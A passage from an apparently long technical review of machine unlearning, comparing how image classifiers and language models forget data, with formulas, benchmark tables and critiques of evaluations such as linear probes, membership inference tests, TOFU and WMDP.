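where $Q$ is the set of all numbers of that length and the rank of $s$ is its place when the model's probabilities put them in order. A 15-digit number that the model finds likeliest of all has an exposure of about 50, and one in the middle has an exposure of 1. Average exposure was between 43 and 109 before unlearning and below 0.001 after either update. An epoch of further training on the corrected text left it between 31 and 57. These scores can't be exact counts, since the formula allows a five-digit number at most 16.6, but the contrast is large. The completions also look right. One corrected model wrote "My telephone number is the book!", which contains neither the digits nor the replacement phrase.

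The first-order update was about a thousand times faster than retraining, and the second-order update was 28 times faster, although it ran on slower hardware. The model's accuracy fell only slightly when the planted sentence affected fewer than 1,000 training points. Warnecke and colleagues also used the updates to correct wrong labels in an image classifier with 1.8 million parameters. The first-order update recovered most of the lost accuracy in about 10 seconds, while retraining took over 15 minutes.

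A method that works on a classifier can therefore also work on a text generator of similar size. The only change needed for sequences is to alter both the preceding characters and the ones to predict. However, the planted number was easy to remove because it appeared in one fixed sentence and a telephone number has hardly any paraphrases, so making one string unlikely removes nearly everything there is to forget. The experiment also had a ready replacement for every digit. It provides little evidence about whether such an update would remove a fact that the model could express in hundreds of ways.

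### Second-order updates with billions of parameters

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, made the second-order approach practical for models with 7 billion parameters. They start from the damage that a small change $\delta$ in the parameters does to the model's predictions on the retain set. Measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, it is approximately

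$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top G\, \delta,$$

where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a relative of the Hessian. The update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}_F(\theta)$$

then raises the forgetting loss $\mathcal{L}_F$ as much as possible for a given amount of damage.

To invert $G$, they use an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes it with two small matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its exact block of $G$ would have about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The two small matrices have 32 million entries in total. The exact formula also involves a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, but K-FAC avoids it by sampling tokens from the model's predictions and averaging over the resulting gradients.

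The table compares their method, K-FADE, with two others on TOFU, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. SOUL is an earlier second-order method that keeps only the diagonal of the matrix and so ignores interactions between parameters. Forget quality is TOFU's p-value for similarity to the retrained model.

| Authors forgotten | Method | Forget quality | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.51 |
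| 5% | K-FADE | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 5% | Retrained | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10% | SOUL | $6 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.58 |
| 10% | SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 10% | K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 10% | Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 |

K-FADE achieved this in a single step. However, McKinney and colleagues chose the best result from several step sizes, and using forget quality to make that choice requires a retrained model. When the model forgot 10% of the authors, the overlap between its wording and the correct answers about retained authors also fell to 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model.

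K-FADE's remaining weakness is the text its model generates. When asked which genre the forgotten author Hina Ameen writes in, the retrained model answered "horror", while K-FADE's model produced a garbled name and then repeated "Hina". Like gradient ascent, K-FADE's update doesn't specify what the model should say instead, which harms text more than labels. The size of the model was still a harder obstacle than this weakness.

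K-FADE also removed hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the general knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Two hundred steps of training on related documents restored nearly all the lost knowledge. McKinney and colleagues could partly reverse this relearning by adding the saved parameter change again. That helps a company that controls the model, but not if anyone can download it.

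Model size is a harder obstacle for the method in *Learning to Unlearn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The method trains a small network to predict a retrained model's parameters from the original parameters and numerical summaries of the training data and the forget set. It does not depend on the number of labels. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, the network produced new parameters in about half a second, while retraining took between 12 and 17 minutes. But the network learns from about 1,000 pairs of models, trained with and without some of the data. Its last hidden layer has 64 units, so in the basic design it would need some 450 billion weights to edit a 7-billion-parameter model.

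### Disobeying a teacher, or imitating an ignorant one

SCRUB, which *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) introduced, treats the original model as a fixed teacher and trains a copy of it, the student. The student should agree with the teacher on the retain set and disagree on the forget set. For a classifier, the disagreement on an image $x$ is the KL divergence

$$d(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{\text{teacher}}(k \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(k \mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(k \mid x)}.$$

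In the notation of *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024), the student minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x \in D_r} d(x) + \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \ell(x,y) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in D_f} d(x),$$

where $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the sizes of the two sets, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights. SCRUB's designers added the retain terms after finding that disagreement on the forget set alone also damaged the model's performance on the retain set.

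For a language model, the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary $V$ at every position of the text:

$$d(q, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid q, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid q, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{student}}(v \mid q, y_{<t})}.$$

Even a short answer has millions of terms, but that is no great burden, because the model computes all those probabilities anyway.

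A greater difficulty is that the formula rewards any disagreement between student and teacher. Suppose the teacher gives 0.70 to Lima, 0.20 to Quito and 0.05 to Cusco. The student can reach a divergence of 1 by lowering Lima to about 0.10. It can also do so by lowering Cusco to about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, which raises Lima to 0.74. This is less of a problem with a confident classifier, because nearly all the probability is on the label it has to forget. In a text, even a confident model can disagree with its teacher about the words around a name without changing its prediction of the name.

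The training step doesn't single out the old answer either. Differentiating the divergence shows that the forget term changes each logit by

$$z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\,(p_{\text{student}}(v) - p_{\text{teacher}}(v)).$$

Since the student starts as an exact copy, this change is zero at first. The ordinary loss on the retain set has to move the student first, and the forget term then widens the gap. The forget term also has no upper limit, a weakness it shares with gradient ascent.

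Little has been published about how well SCRUB works on text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the hazardous-knowledge questions that McKinney and colleagues used, reports that SCRUB performed poorly on a language model, even after the researchers tried different numbers of forgetting steps. It suggests that SCRUB failed because earlier work had found that the method does badly when most of the relevant training examples are missing, and nobody has a complete list of the texts from which a model learned about dangerous biology. That explanation is unrelated to the form of the output, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the form contributed. Researchers still use SCRUB as a baseline for language models, for instance in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026).

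A related method trains the student to imitate an "incompetent" teacher on the forget set. According to *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers working on language models have largely overlooked it. The choice of teacher matters a great deal for text. A teacher that picks tokens uniformly at random gives a flat distribution, which is a poor target for text and, according to the paper, makes the method equivalent to one of the losses Yao and colleagues used. A small language model that has not memorised the forget set would be more useful, because it could predict the grammar confidently but not the name. It would need the same vocabulary as the student, and it might still have learned widely repeated facts.

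### From antlers to names

Some methods have one version for image classifiers and another for language models, and comparing the two shows what their designers had to change. To make an image classifier forget the class "deer", Chang and colleagues first find a visual concept that supports the label, here "antler". They locate it in each deer picture, paste a piece of an aeroplane with propellers over it, label the result "airplane" and train the classifier further.

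For language models, everything the model knows about an author takes the place of the class. The researchers have to draw out that knowledge with questions, and they needed 72 to 95 questions to cover 95% of the chosen facts about two TOFU authors. They then look for the words in the answers that contributed most to the answers' probability, just as they look for a region of a picture with a classifier. They replace the five highest-ranked words and the author's name with asterisks, then train the model on the masked answers. The loss is the same as for the classifier, with one softmax per position.

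The classifier's accuracy on deer fell to zero, and its accuracy on the other classes was 96.7%, compared with 93.9% for the retrained model. The concept contributed little to this result. Changing only the labels also brought deer accuracy to zero, while changing only the pictures left it at about 98%. In the text version, masking random words worked about as well as masking the selected ones, as long as the author's name was also masked.

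The measure of success also narrowed to whether an author's name appeared in the answer, so a reply could pass while still stating the forgotten fact. In tests on two authors with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the authors' names appeared in all the answers to the original questions before unlearning and in none afterwards. The same was true of nearly all the paraphrased questions. In one of Chang and colleagues' training examples, the question is what message Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti conveys in his novels. The masked answer hides his name but still includes "promoting tolerance, empathy, and the appreciation of diverse cultures", so the model is trained to give information it was supposed to forget.

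## Do image classifiers really forget so easily?

The claim that language models are harder to make forget assumes that image classifiers forget easily. The evidence for that is mostly low forget accuracy, which is accuracy on the data the classifier was meant to forget. For instance, it fell to zero when Chang and colleagues removed the class "deer". But a classifier that never gives the label "deer" may still contain everything it needs to tell deer from other animals.

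### Zero accuracy with the features intact

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked for such leftovers by treating a classifier as two parts. All the layers except the last turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. The last layer turns the features into logits,

$$z = W\phi(x) + b,$$

where each row of $W$ holds the weights for one label and $b$ is a list of constants. Forget accuracy can fall to zero even if only this last layer changes.

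They used a linear probe to examine the features alone. They discarded the network's last layer, froze the rest, and trained a new last layer on the full training set, including the removed class with its correct labels. If the new layer recognises that class in test pictures, the features still separate it from the others.

They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then removed each class in turn. Random relabeling lowered accuracy on the removed class from 94.0% to zero, but on the other nine only from 94.0% to 92.9%. By the usual measures this is almost perfect unlearning. Yet the linear probe still recognised the removed class in 92.5% of its test pictures. When they tracked the removal of the aeroplane class, the network stopped giving that label within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

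Their explanation starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in a classifier's training. The features of each class gather tightly around their average $\mu_k$, and the weights $w_k$ for the label point in the same direction as that average. Gao and colleagues prove that if this pattern holds exactly and the averages stay fixed, gradient ascent on class $k$ combined with ordinary training on the rest leads to

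$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

The weights for the removed label end up pointing directly away from its pictures. The theorem assumes that the features don't change, so it shows only that changing the last layer is enough. But the trained networks showed the same misalignment for the removed label, while the weights for the other labels stayed close to their averages.

Training only the last layer worked as well as training the whole network. With random relabeling, it gave 0% accuracy on the removed class and 93.4% on the others. This leaves the original model's features unchanged, so they still hold all their information about the removed class. A developer could get much the same result without training, by deleting the class's label from the list of possible outputs.

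### What the probe can't tell

The probe also works on a retrained model that never saw the class, so the 92.5% is not the amount the network remembers. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the removed classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SCRUB is the teacher-and-student method described earlier.

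| Classes removed | Original | Random relabeling | SCRUB | NegGrad+ | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 74.8 | 67.1 | 77.4 |
| 3 of 10 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 78.2 | 73.9 | 67.3 |
| 1 of 100 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 67.2 | 85.2 |
| 10 of 100 | 75.9 | 72.1 | 66.9 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 1 of 200 | 60.8 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 46.4 |
| 20 of 200 | 66.1 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 30.4 |

The features a network learns from nine classes are often good enough for a probe to learn a tenth from labelled pictures. Only probe accuracy above the retrained model's can therefore count as memory. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, the original model scores 16.7 points above the retrained one, and random relabeling closes just 1.5 points of that gap. SCRUB and NegGrad+ score below the retrained model, so the probe finds no sign of leftover memory in either case here.

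With one of the 100 classes removed, the retrained model scores higher on the probe than the original. The retrained model never saw that class, so the probe must be measuring something besides memory of it. The figures are also noisy, since they average over five classes with 100 test pictures each, and results vary widely between classes. The evidence is clearer when more classes are removed. With 20 of 200 removed, the retrained model falls to 30.4%, while every unlearning method in the table stays above 54%.

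The probe is least informative for networks that start from a general pre-trained model. Gao and colleagues also tested a Vision Transformer, another type of image network, pre-trained on the large ImageNet collection and then trained on CIFAR-10. The probe scored 98.2% on the original and 97.7% on the retrained version. Retraining repeated only the CIFAR-10 training, so both versions started with the same features from ImageNet.

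A high probe score shows that anyone who has the network's parameters and some labelled pictures can easily restore the class, but someone who sees only the network's labels can't. Removing the label may be enough for a company that wants its public classifier to stop naming a person, unless the company publishes the model.

Gao and colleagues propose a remedy that ties each label's weights to the average features of its class, so the last layer can't simply shift its weights away from those features. Combined with UNSIR, a method that damages the class with specially designed noise and then repairs the rest, the remedy lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%, though the network itself still labelled 12.9% of the removed class correctly. Combined with random relabeling, it left the probe at 85.7% and the network's own accuracy at 80.7%. Gao and colleagues write that these methods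 consistently score well below the retrained model on the probe, but 85.7% is above the retrained model's 77.4%. Scoring far below the retrained model isn't obviously better anyway, since it means destroying features that the network would have learned from the retained pictures alone.

### Ten, a hundred and two hundred labels

The same experiments roughly test whether the number of possible outputs matters. If it did, forget accuracy should be harder to lower with 200 labels than with ten. The next table gives the networks' own accuracy on the removed classes, without a probe. SalUn uses random relabeling but updates only the parameters most relevant to the forget set. SVD edits the parameters directly to suppress features specific to the removed classes.

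| Method | 1 of 10 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 200 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabeling | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 9.7 |
| SVD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

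Random relabeling leaves at most about 1% whether there are 10, 100 or 200 labels, and NegGrad+ does at least as well. Some other methods do worse when there are more labels, especially if many classes must be forgotten. SVD fails just as badly with three classes out of ten, so its failure has little to do with the number of labels.

This is weak evidence that output size doesn't matter, because several other things change along with the number of labels. The 200-class network is a ResNet-50, which is larger than the ResNet-18 used for the other two sets. Gao and colleagues also chose different learning rates for each dataset, and for random relabeling the highest was thirty times the lowest. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, while the others have 500. Each group of ten classes in CIFAR-100 consists of two families of related things, while the groups of 20 in Tiny-ImageNet are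 consecutive numbers on the list. The result also doesn't hold for every network. After random relabeling, the Vision Transformer still had 7.2% accuracy on a single Tiny-ImageNet class. And 200 labels are far fewer than the 128,000 tokens Llama 3 chooses from at every step.

*Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* compares networks trained on the same pictures with different labels. The forget set is the CIFAR-100 pictures of boys and girls. One network has all 100 labels, including "boy" and "girl", while another has only broad labels such as "people". Gradient ascent and further training on the retain set both came close to the retrained model with the detailed labels, but neither did with the broad ones. The network with broad labels had learned to give boys, girls and other people the same label, so their features lay close together, and training that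 changed how it classified the boys and girls also changed how it classified the other people.

In this experiment, the network with fewer outputs was harder to make forget. This was because of how the labels divide up the pictures, not how many there are, but the result still shows that having few outputs doesn't guarantee that a network will forget easily.

### When the retrained model still gets it right

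All these tests remove whole classes, but a request from one person usually concerns a few pictures, and forget accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has forgotten them. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training pictures and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model still labelled 94.7% of the removed pictures correctly, compared with 94.4% of new test pictures and nearly all of the pictures it had trained on.

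Perfect unlearning of random pictures should therefore lower forget accuracy by only about five percentage points, which is two or three more mistakes in a forget set of fifty. If the model unlearns a whole class, forget accuracy should fall from 94% to zero, so partial failure is much easier to see.

Researchers often add a membership inference test, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in the training data. A common version learns one rule for all pictures by comparing the model's confidence on retained pictures with its confidence on test pictures. When Fan and colleagues applied such a rule to the retrained model, it classed 87% of the removed pictures as training data, although the model had never seen them. An unlearned model with the same result would have matched the retrained one, even though the test mostly identifies pictures that are easy to recognise rather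 than pictures the model has seen.

### A separate test for each example

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, use a stricter test that learns a different rule for each example. For a given picture, they train many models that learned and then unlearned it, and many that never saw it. They record each model's probability $p$ for the correct label, rescaled to $\log(p/(1-p))$, and fit a normal distribution to each group. If the model under test gives the rescaled value $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the picture is

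$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ describe the models that unlearned the picture, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ those that never saw it.

Suppose the average score is 4 for models that unlearned a picture and 1 for models that never saw it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A model that scores 3 gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and the formula gives a 0.82 chance that it trained on the picture. A single rule for all pictures could easily get this wrong, because models might score 3 or more on an easier picture they never saw.

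The test takes a lot of computing. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They made 40 unlearned versions of each network with every method, removing 200 pictures from one class each time, for a total of 10,240 networks per method. They used half to build the test and half to try it out, with 128 networks of each kind for every picture.

Before unlearning, both the single rule and the per-example test classified membership correctly more than 78% of the time, against 50% by chance. After either SCRUB or a method that trains on the retain set while pushing many parameters towards zero, the single rule was right less than 55% of the time. The per-example test's margin over chance was two to three times as large. These two methods therefore removed a good part of the evidence of membership, but much less than the single rule suggested. Both tests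 ranked the methods in a similar order, so the single rule may still be useful for comparisons that need little compute.

Results also vary between pictures, which the averages don't show. Under every method, some of the forgotten pictures became easier to identify as former training data. NegGrad+ also made membership easier to detect for nearly 70% of the retained pictures, perhaps because it trains on them further. Chance affects the results too. Hayes and colleagues unlearned one picture in 100 networks that differed only in the order of the training data, and the test failed to detect it in ten of them.

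They then ran the same kind of test on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They trained it further on 1,000 ordinary prompts with good answers and 300 examples of their own: 100 random strings, 100 with invented personal details such as a salary, and 100 with false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheddar and cardboard. After 15 passes through the data, the model had memorised all 300. The researchers then removed one group at a time, by gradient ascent or by further training on the retained data.

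For the personal details and the false answers, the per-example test's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher. For the random strings, the test was least accurate after two passes of further training on the retained data, but its accuracy then rose to 100%. By then the strings had become less likely than in models that had never seen them, and this difference identified them as reliably as a higher likelihood would have.

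Stopping separately for each string didn't solve this. Hayes and colleagues stopped unlearning each one once its probability was as low as in models that had never seen it. Many of these strings still kept becoming less likely, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings. When training ended, with more than half the strings dropped, the test was still right over 75% of the time.

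They conclude that unlearning language is "just as hard as vision" if one uses the right test, but the experiments don't quite establish that. They didn't try the two methods that did best on images, SCRUB and the sparse one, on PaLM 2. The language model had also memorised its examples completely, and the test used only ten models of each kind. The results do show that approximate methods fail to hide individual examples in both kinds of model.

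The comparison is also narrow because the test reduces each model to a single number. It uses the probability of one label for an image and the loss on one exact wording for a text, so it ignores paraphrases of the text.

### What makes a picture hard to forget

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied why some forget sets cause more trouble than others. One factor is memorization, which they measure for a picture $i$ with label $y_i$ as

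$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}].$$

Networks might label an ordinary photograph of a cat correctly 98% of the time if it was in their training set and 96% of the time if it wasn't, which gives it a score of 0.02. A photograph of a cat in a strange pose might score 0.85, because hardly any networks label it correctly without training on it.

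The unlearning score measures how closely the unlearned model's accuracy matches the retrained model's on the forget, retain and test sets. It multiplies three terms, each equal to 1 minus the difference in accuracy on one set, so a perfect match scores 1. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for forget sets of 3,000 pictures.

| Method | Least memorized | Middle | Most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
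| No unlearning | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Further training on retain set | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Random relabeling | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

For the least memorized pictures, the original model already behaves like the retrained one, and most unlearning methods can only make the two less alike. Relabeling does the most harm there because it trains the model on wrong labels for pictures that the retrained model gets right. The retrained model is usually wrong on the most memorized pictures, so relabeling produces a model that behaves much like it on those.

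The other factor is entanglement, meaning how far the forget and retain sets overlap in the network's features:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i \in D_r}(\phi_i-\mu_r)^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j \in D_f}(\phi_j-\mu_f)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left((\mu_r-\mu)^2+(\mu_f-\mu)^2\right)}.$$

The top of the fraction is the spread within each set, and the bottom is the distance of the two sets' averages, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$, from the overall average $\mu$. A high value means the sets are mixed together. As entanglement rose, the score for random relabeling fell from 0.77 to 0.44, while the score for further training on the retain set fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing a wrong label onto one picture also changes the labels the model predicts for its neighbours, many of which are in the retain set.

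Their experiment doesn't fully separate entanglement from memorization. The average memorization score was 0.08 in the least entangled forget set and 0.39 in the most entangled one, so some of the apparent effect of entanglement may come from memorization. The boys and girls under the label "people" are better evidence for entanglement, since those pictures were the same for both networks.

Fan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about memorization. They searched for the forget sets that are hardest to remove by looking for pictures on which a model would still do well after unlearning. The search mostly found common, easily learned pictures. In a set of celebrity portraits where the task was to recognise blond hair, the chosen pictures included many blond women, who are typical of that set. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model labelled every picture in the chosen forget set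 correctly. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of picture the easiest to remove.

The disagreement is about what makes a set hard to forget. Fan and colleagues call a set hard if the model still labels it correctly after unlearning, and Zhao and colleagues call it hard if the unlearned model differs from the retrained one. By the second standard, the unlearned model should still label a picture correctly if the retrained model does. Forcing a change makes such pictures stand out. After random relabeling, the network still labelled 98% of the chosen pictures correctly, but a single-rule membership test now classed 97% of them as never seen. When the same test was applied to the retrained model, which had never seen the pictures, it classed none of them as never seen.

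Zhao and colleagues use these differences to choose a method for each part of a mixed forget set. On CIFAR-10, they left the least memorized pictures alone, trained further on retained data to remove the middle group, and used SalUn for the most memorized. This combination scored 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the best single method they tried on the whole set. Leaving pictures alone makes sense if the aim is to match the retrained model's accuracy. It is harder to justify to someone who has asked for their photograph to be deleted, because the photograph still influences the parameters, and the membership test in this study was again a single rule for all pictures.

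## How much of the difficulty is due to the outputs?

Image classifiers forget less completely than their low accuracy on the data they were meant to forget suggests, so part of the apparent gap between classifiers and language models exists because the tests for classifiers are easier to pass. The language model's enormous range of possible outputs may explain the rest, but language models usually differ from classifiers in several other ways too.

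### Four other explanations

Yao and colleagues' 2023 list includes three of the four difficulties: the size of language models, training data that researchers often can't inspect, and the lack of a retrained model for comparison. The fourth is that the forget and retain data may have so much in common that any change in how the model handles one affects how it handles the other.

Missing data and missing retrained models make real unlearning requests harder, but they can't explain the failures on TOFU, where experimenters have all the relevant data and a retrained model. After NPO, for example, Li and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model still gave answers close in meaning to the ones it was meant to forget.

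The effect of size is less clear. Di Gennaro and colleagues saw no sign that unlearning became harder as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but even the smallest of these models is far larger than a typical test classifier. Warnecke and colleagues made a text generator with 3.3 million parameters forget a planted telephone number with a single update. This may have worked because the model was small, or because there are few other ways to write a telephone number.

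Shared knowledge is the hardest explanation to exclude. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, looked for it in TOFU using 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. They conclude that the benchmark contains regularities that link the retain set to the forget set. For instance, an author's name may hint at a birthplace. An unlearned model could then work out some forgotten answers from what it was supposed to keep. But part of the gain may come from practice at multiple-choice questions. Classifiers have a similar problem, as the pictures of boys and girls under the label "people" showed.

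### Four options instead of free text

The WMDP benchmark tests hazardous knowledge with four-option questions, so it reduces a language model's output to one of four letters. Random guessing would score 25% on average. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly. Feng and colleagues cite a score of 29.9% after RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal representations of a topic instead of suppressing particular answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues give 26% for another method, NPO.

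The biology test has just under 1,300 questions, so a model that guessed every answer would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of tests. NPO's score is in that range and RMU's is slightly above it. If a model knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{4}.$$

By this formula, the original model could give about 53% of the answers without guessing, and the RMU model about 7%. The score fell almost to chance despite the model's size, and even though nobody had a complete list of the relevant training texts or a retrained model.

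However, a score near chance doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* defines the model's answer as the option with the highest predicted probability. Suppose a damaged model gives 0.99 to a meaningless token, 0.004 to "B" and less to the other letters. The test records its answer as B, so a model that can no longer answer anything scores about the same as one that guesses.

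NPO's score seems to be partly of this kind. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and counted a success if any was right, but the score stayed at 26% however many they sampled. Picking a letter at random each time would have found the right answer within eight attempts for 90% of the questions, so the NPO model must have kept giving the same answer. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it over 90% of the time. They take this as a sign of excessive forgetting, but a habit of choosing the last letter would produce the same result unless the order of the options also varied.

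They also asked for free-text answers without showing the options, and had another language model judge whether the replies revealed the correct answer. The NPO model wrote gibberish and leaked nothing. The RMU model leaked almost nothing when sampling stayed close to its most likely tokens, but with unrestricted sampling, leakage clearly rose with the number of attempts. RMU's four-option score also rose with repeated sampling, but guessing would produce the same rise. The free-text result is better evidence of remaining knowledge, because a hazardous explanation is much harder to guess than a letter. However, the test did not include a model retrained without the relevant data, which would show how much such a model would get right.

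Models that haven't undergone unlearning also do worse without multiple-choice options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text formats on 850 paired answers about the news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without them, and the gap ranged from about 11 points for one model to 22 for another. If a model scores lower on free-text than on multiple-choice questions after unlearning, the difference may therefore reflect only the format, unless the gap is larger than it was before unlearning.

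Some multiple-choice questions don't make sense without their options, such as those asking which of several statements is false. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training data, used a language model to identify the WMDP biology questions that do make sense without them. A fair comparison of performance with and without options would use only those questions.

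How much a model appears to have forgotten can depend on the scoring rule, even when the options stay the same. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an adversarial prefix nearly restored an unlearned model's original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but it helped very little when they scored the text of the answers.

WMDP limits the model to four answers only during the test. RMU still trains the model on whole documents, and outside the test the model can write anything. The low scores show that success is easier to reach when the test allows only four answers, but they don't show how unlearning would affect a language model that could only ever give one of four answers.

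### Sequences of ten tokens

A more controlled experiment keeps the sequences but shrinks the vocabulary. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced SimNPO, trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences of the numbers 1 to 10. Markov chains generated the sequences, so each number depends only on the one before it. The retain chain mostly moves among 1, 2 and 3, one forget chain among 4, 5 and 6, and another among 7, 8 and 9. After 4, for example, the first forget chain gives 4, 5 and 6 a probability of 0.267 each, and the other seven numbers 0.029 each. The model learned from 8,000 retain sequences and 4,000 from each forget chain.

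Even with ten tokens, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of length 20. But the experimenters know the true probabilities at every step, and retraining takes little compute. They measure forgetting by the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the forget chain, so a higher value means less knowledge of the chain. The retrained model scores 0.44.

We can check that value by hand. The retain chain sometimes moves to a number outside its group, then to any of the ten numbers with equal probability. A model trained only on that chain should therefore give each number a probability of 0.1 after 4. Averaging the divergence over all positions in the forget sequences gives between 0.43 and 0.47, depending on sequence length and the direction of the divergence. (According to the appendix, the retrained model was trained only on the forget data, but this must be a mistake, since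 such a model would score close to zero.) Perfect forgetting therefore means lowering a probability from 0.267 to 0.1. A method that lowers it further scores higher but moves away from the retrained model.

In the first experiment, the sequences of one forget chain had 20 tokens and those of the other had 5. To reach 0.44 on the short sequences, NPO did more damage to the retained behaviour than SimNPO did. NPO's loss adds up over tokens, so at the start a 20-token sequence pushes on the parameters roughly four times as hard as a 5-token one. SimNPO divides by the length $|y|$ and leaves out the original model:

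$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\left(1 + p_\theta(y \mid q)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right].$$

NPO shows a similar imbalance on TOFU, with a full vocabulary. Its forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. The imbalance comes from summing the loss over a sequence and doesn't require a large vocabulary. A single-label classifier can't have this problem because all its outputs have the same length.

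The second experiment gave all sequences the same length but left one forget chain out of the original training. NPO again affected the two chains unequally, although their possible outputs were identical. The same happened on TOFU when the model had learned only half of the forget set. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 for the half it had learned and 0.47 for the half it hadn't, while SimNPO's was 0.70 for both. How well a model has learned something can therefore matter a great deal to unlearning, even when the possible outputs are the same.

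The Markov chain experiments separate the effects of vocabulary size and model size from the effect of the sequential form. They can't test whether many wordings of one fact make forgetting harder, because the chains contain no facts or paraphrases.

### One method on labels, chains and text

*IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests several unlearning methods on image classifiers, ten-number sequences and TOFU. The paper's own method, also called IMU, is gradient ascent with more weight on the examples that most support the model's knowledge of the forget set. The table shows the results of removing one CIFAR-10 class without retained data, averaged over the ten classes.

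| Method | Forget accuracy | Accuracy on retained training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 99.5 | 94.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 75.9 | 72.4 |
| NPO | 0.2 | 91.6 | 85.8 |
| IMU | 0.2 | 98.9 | 93.4 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.4 |

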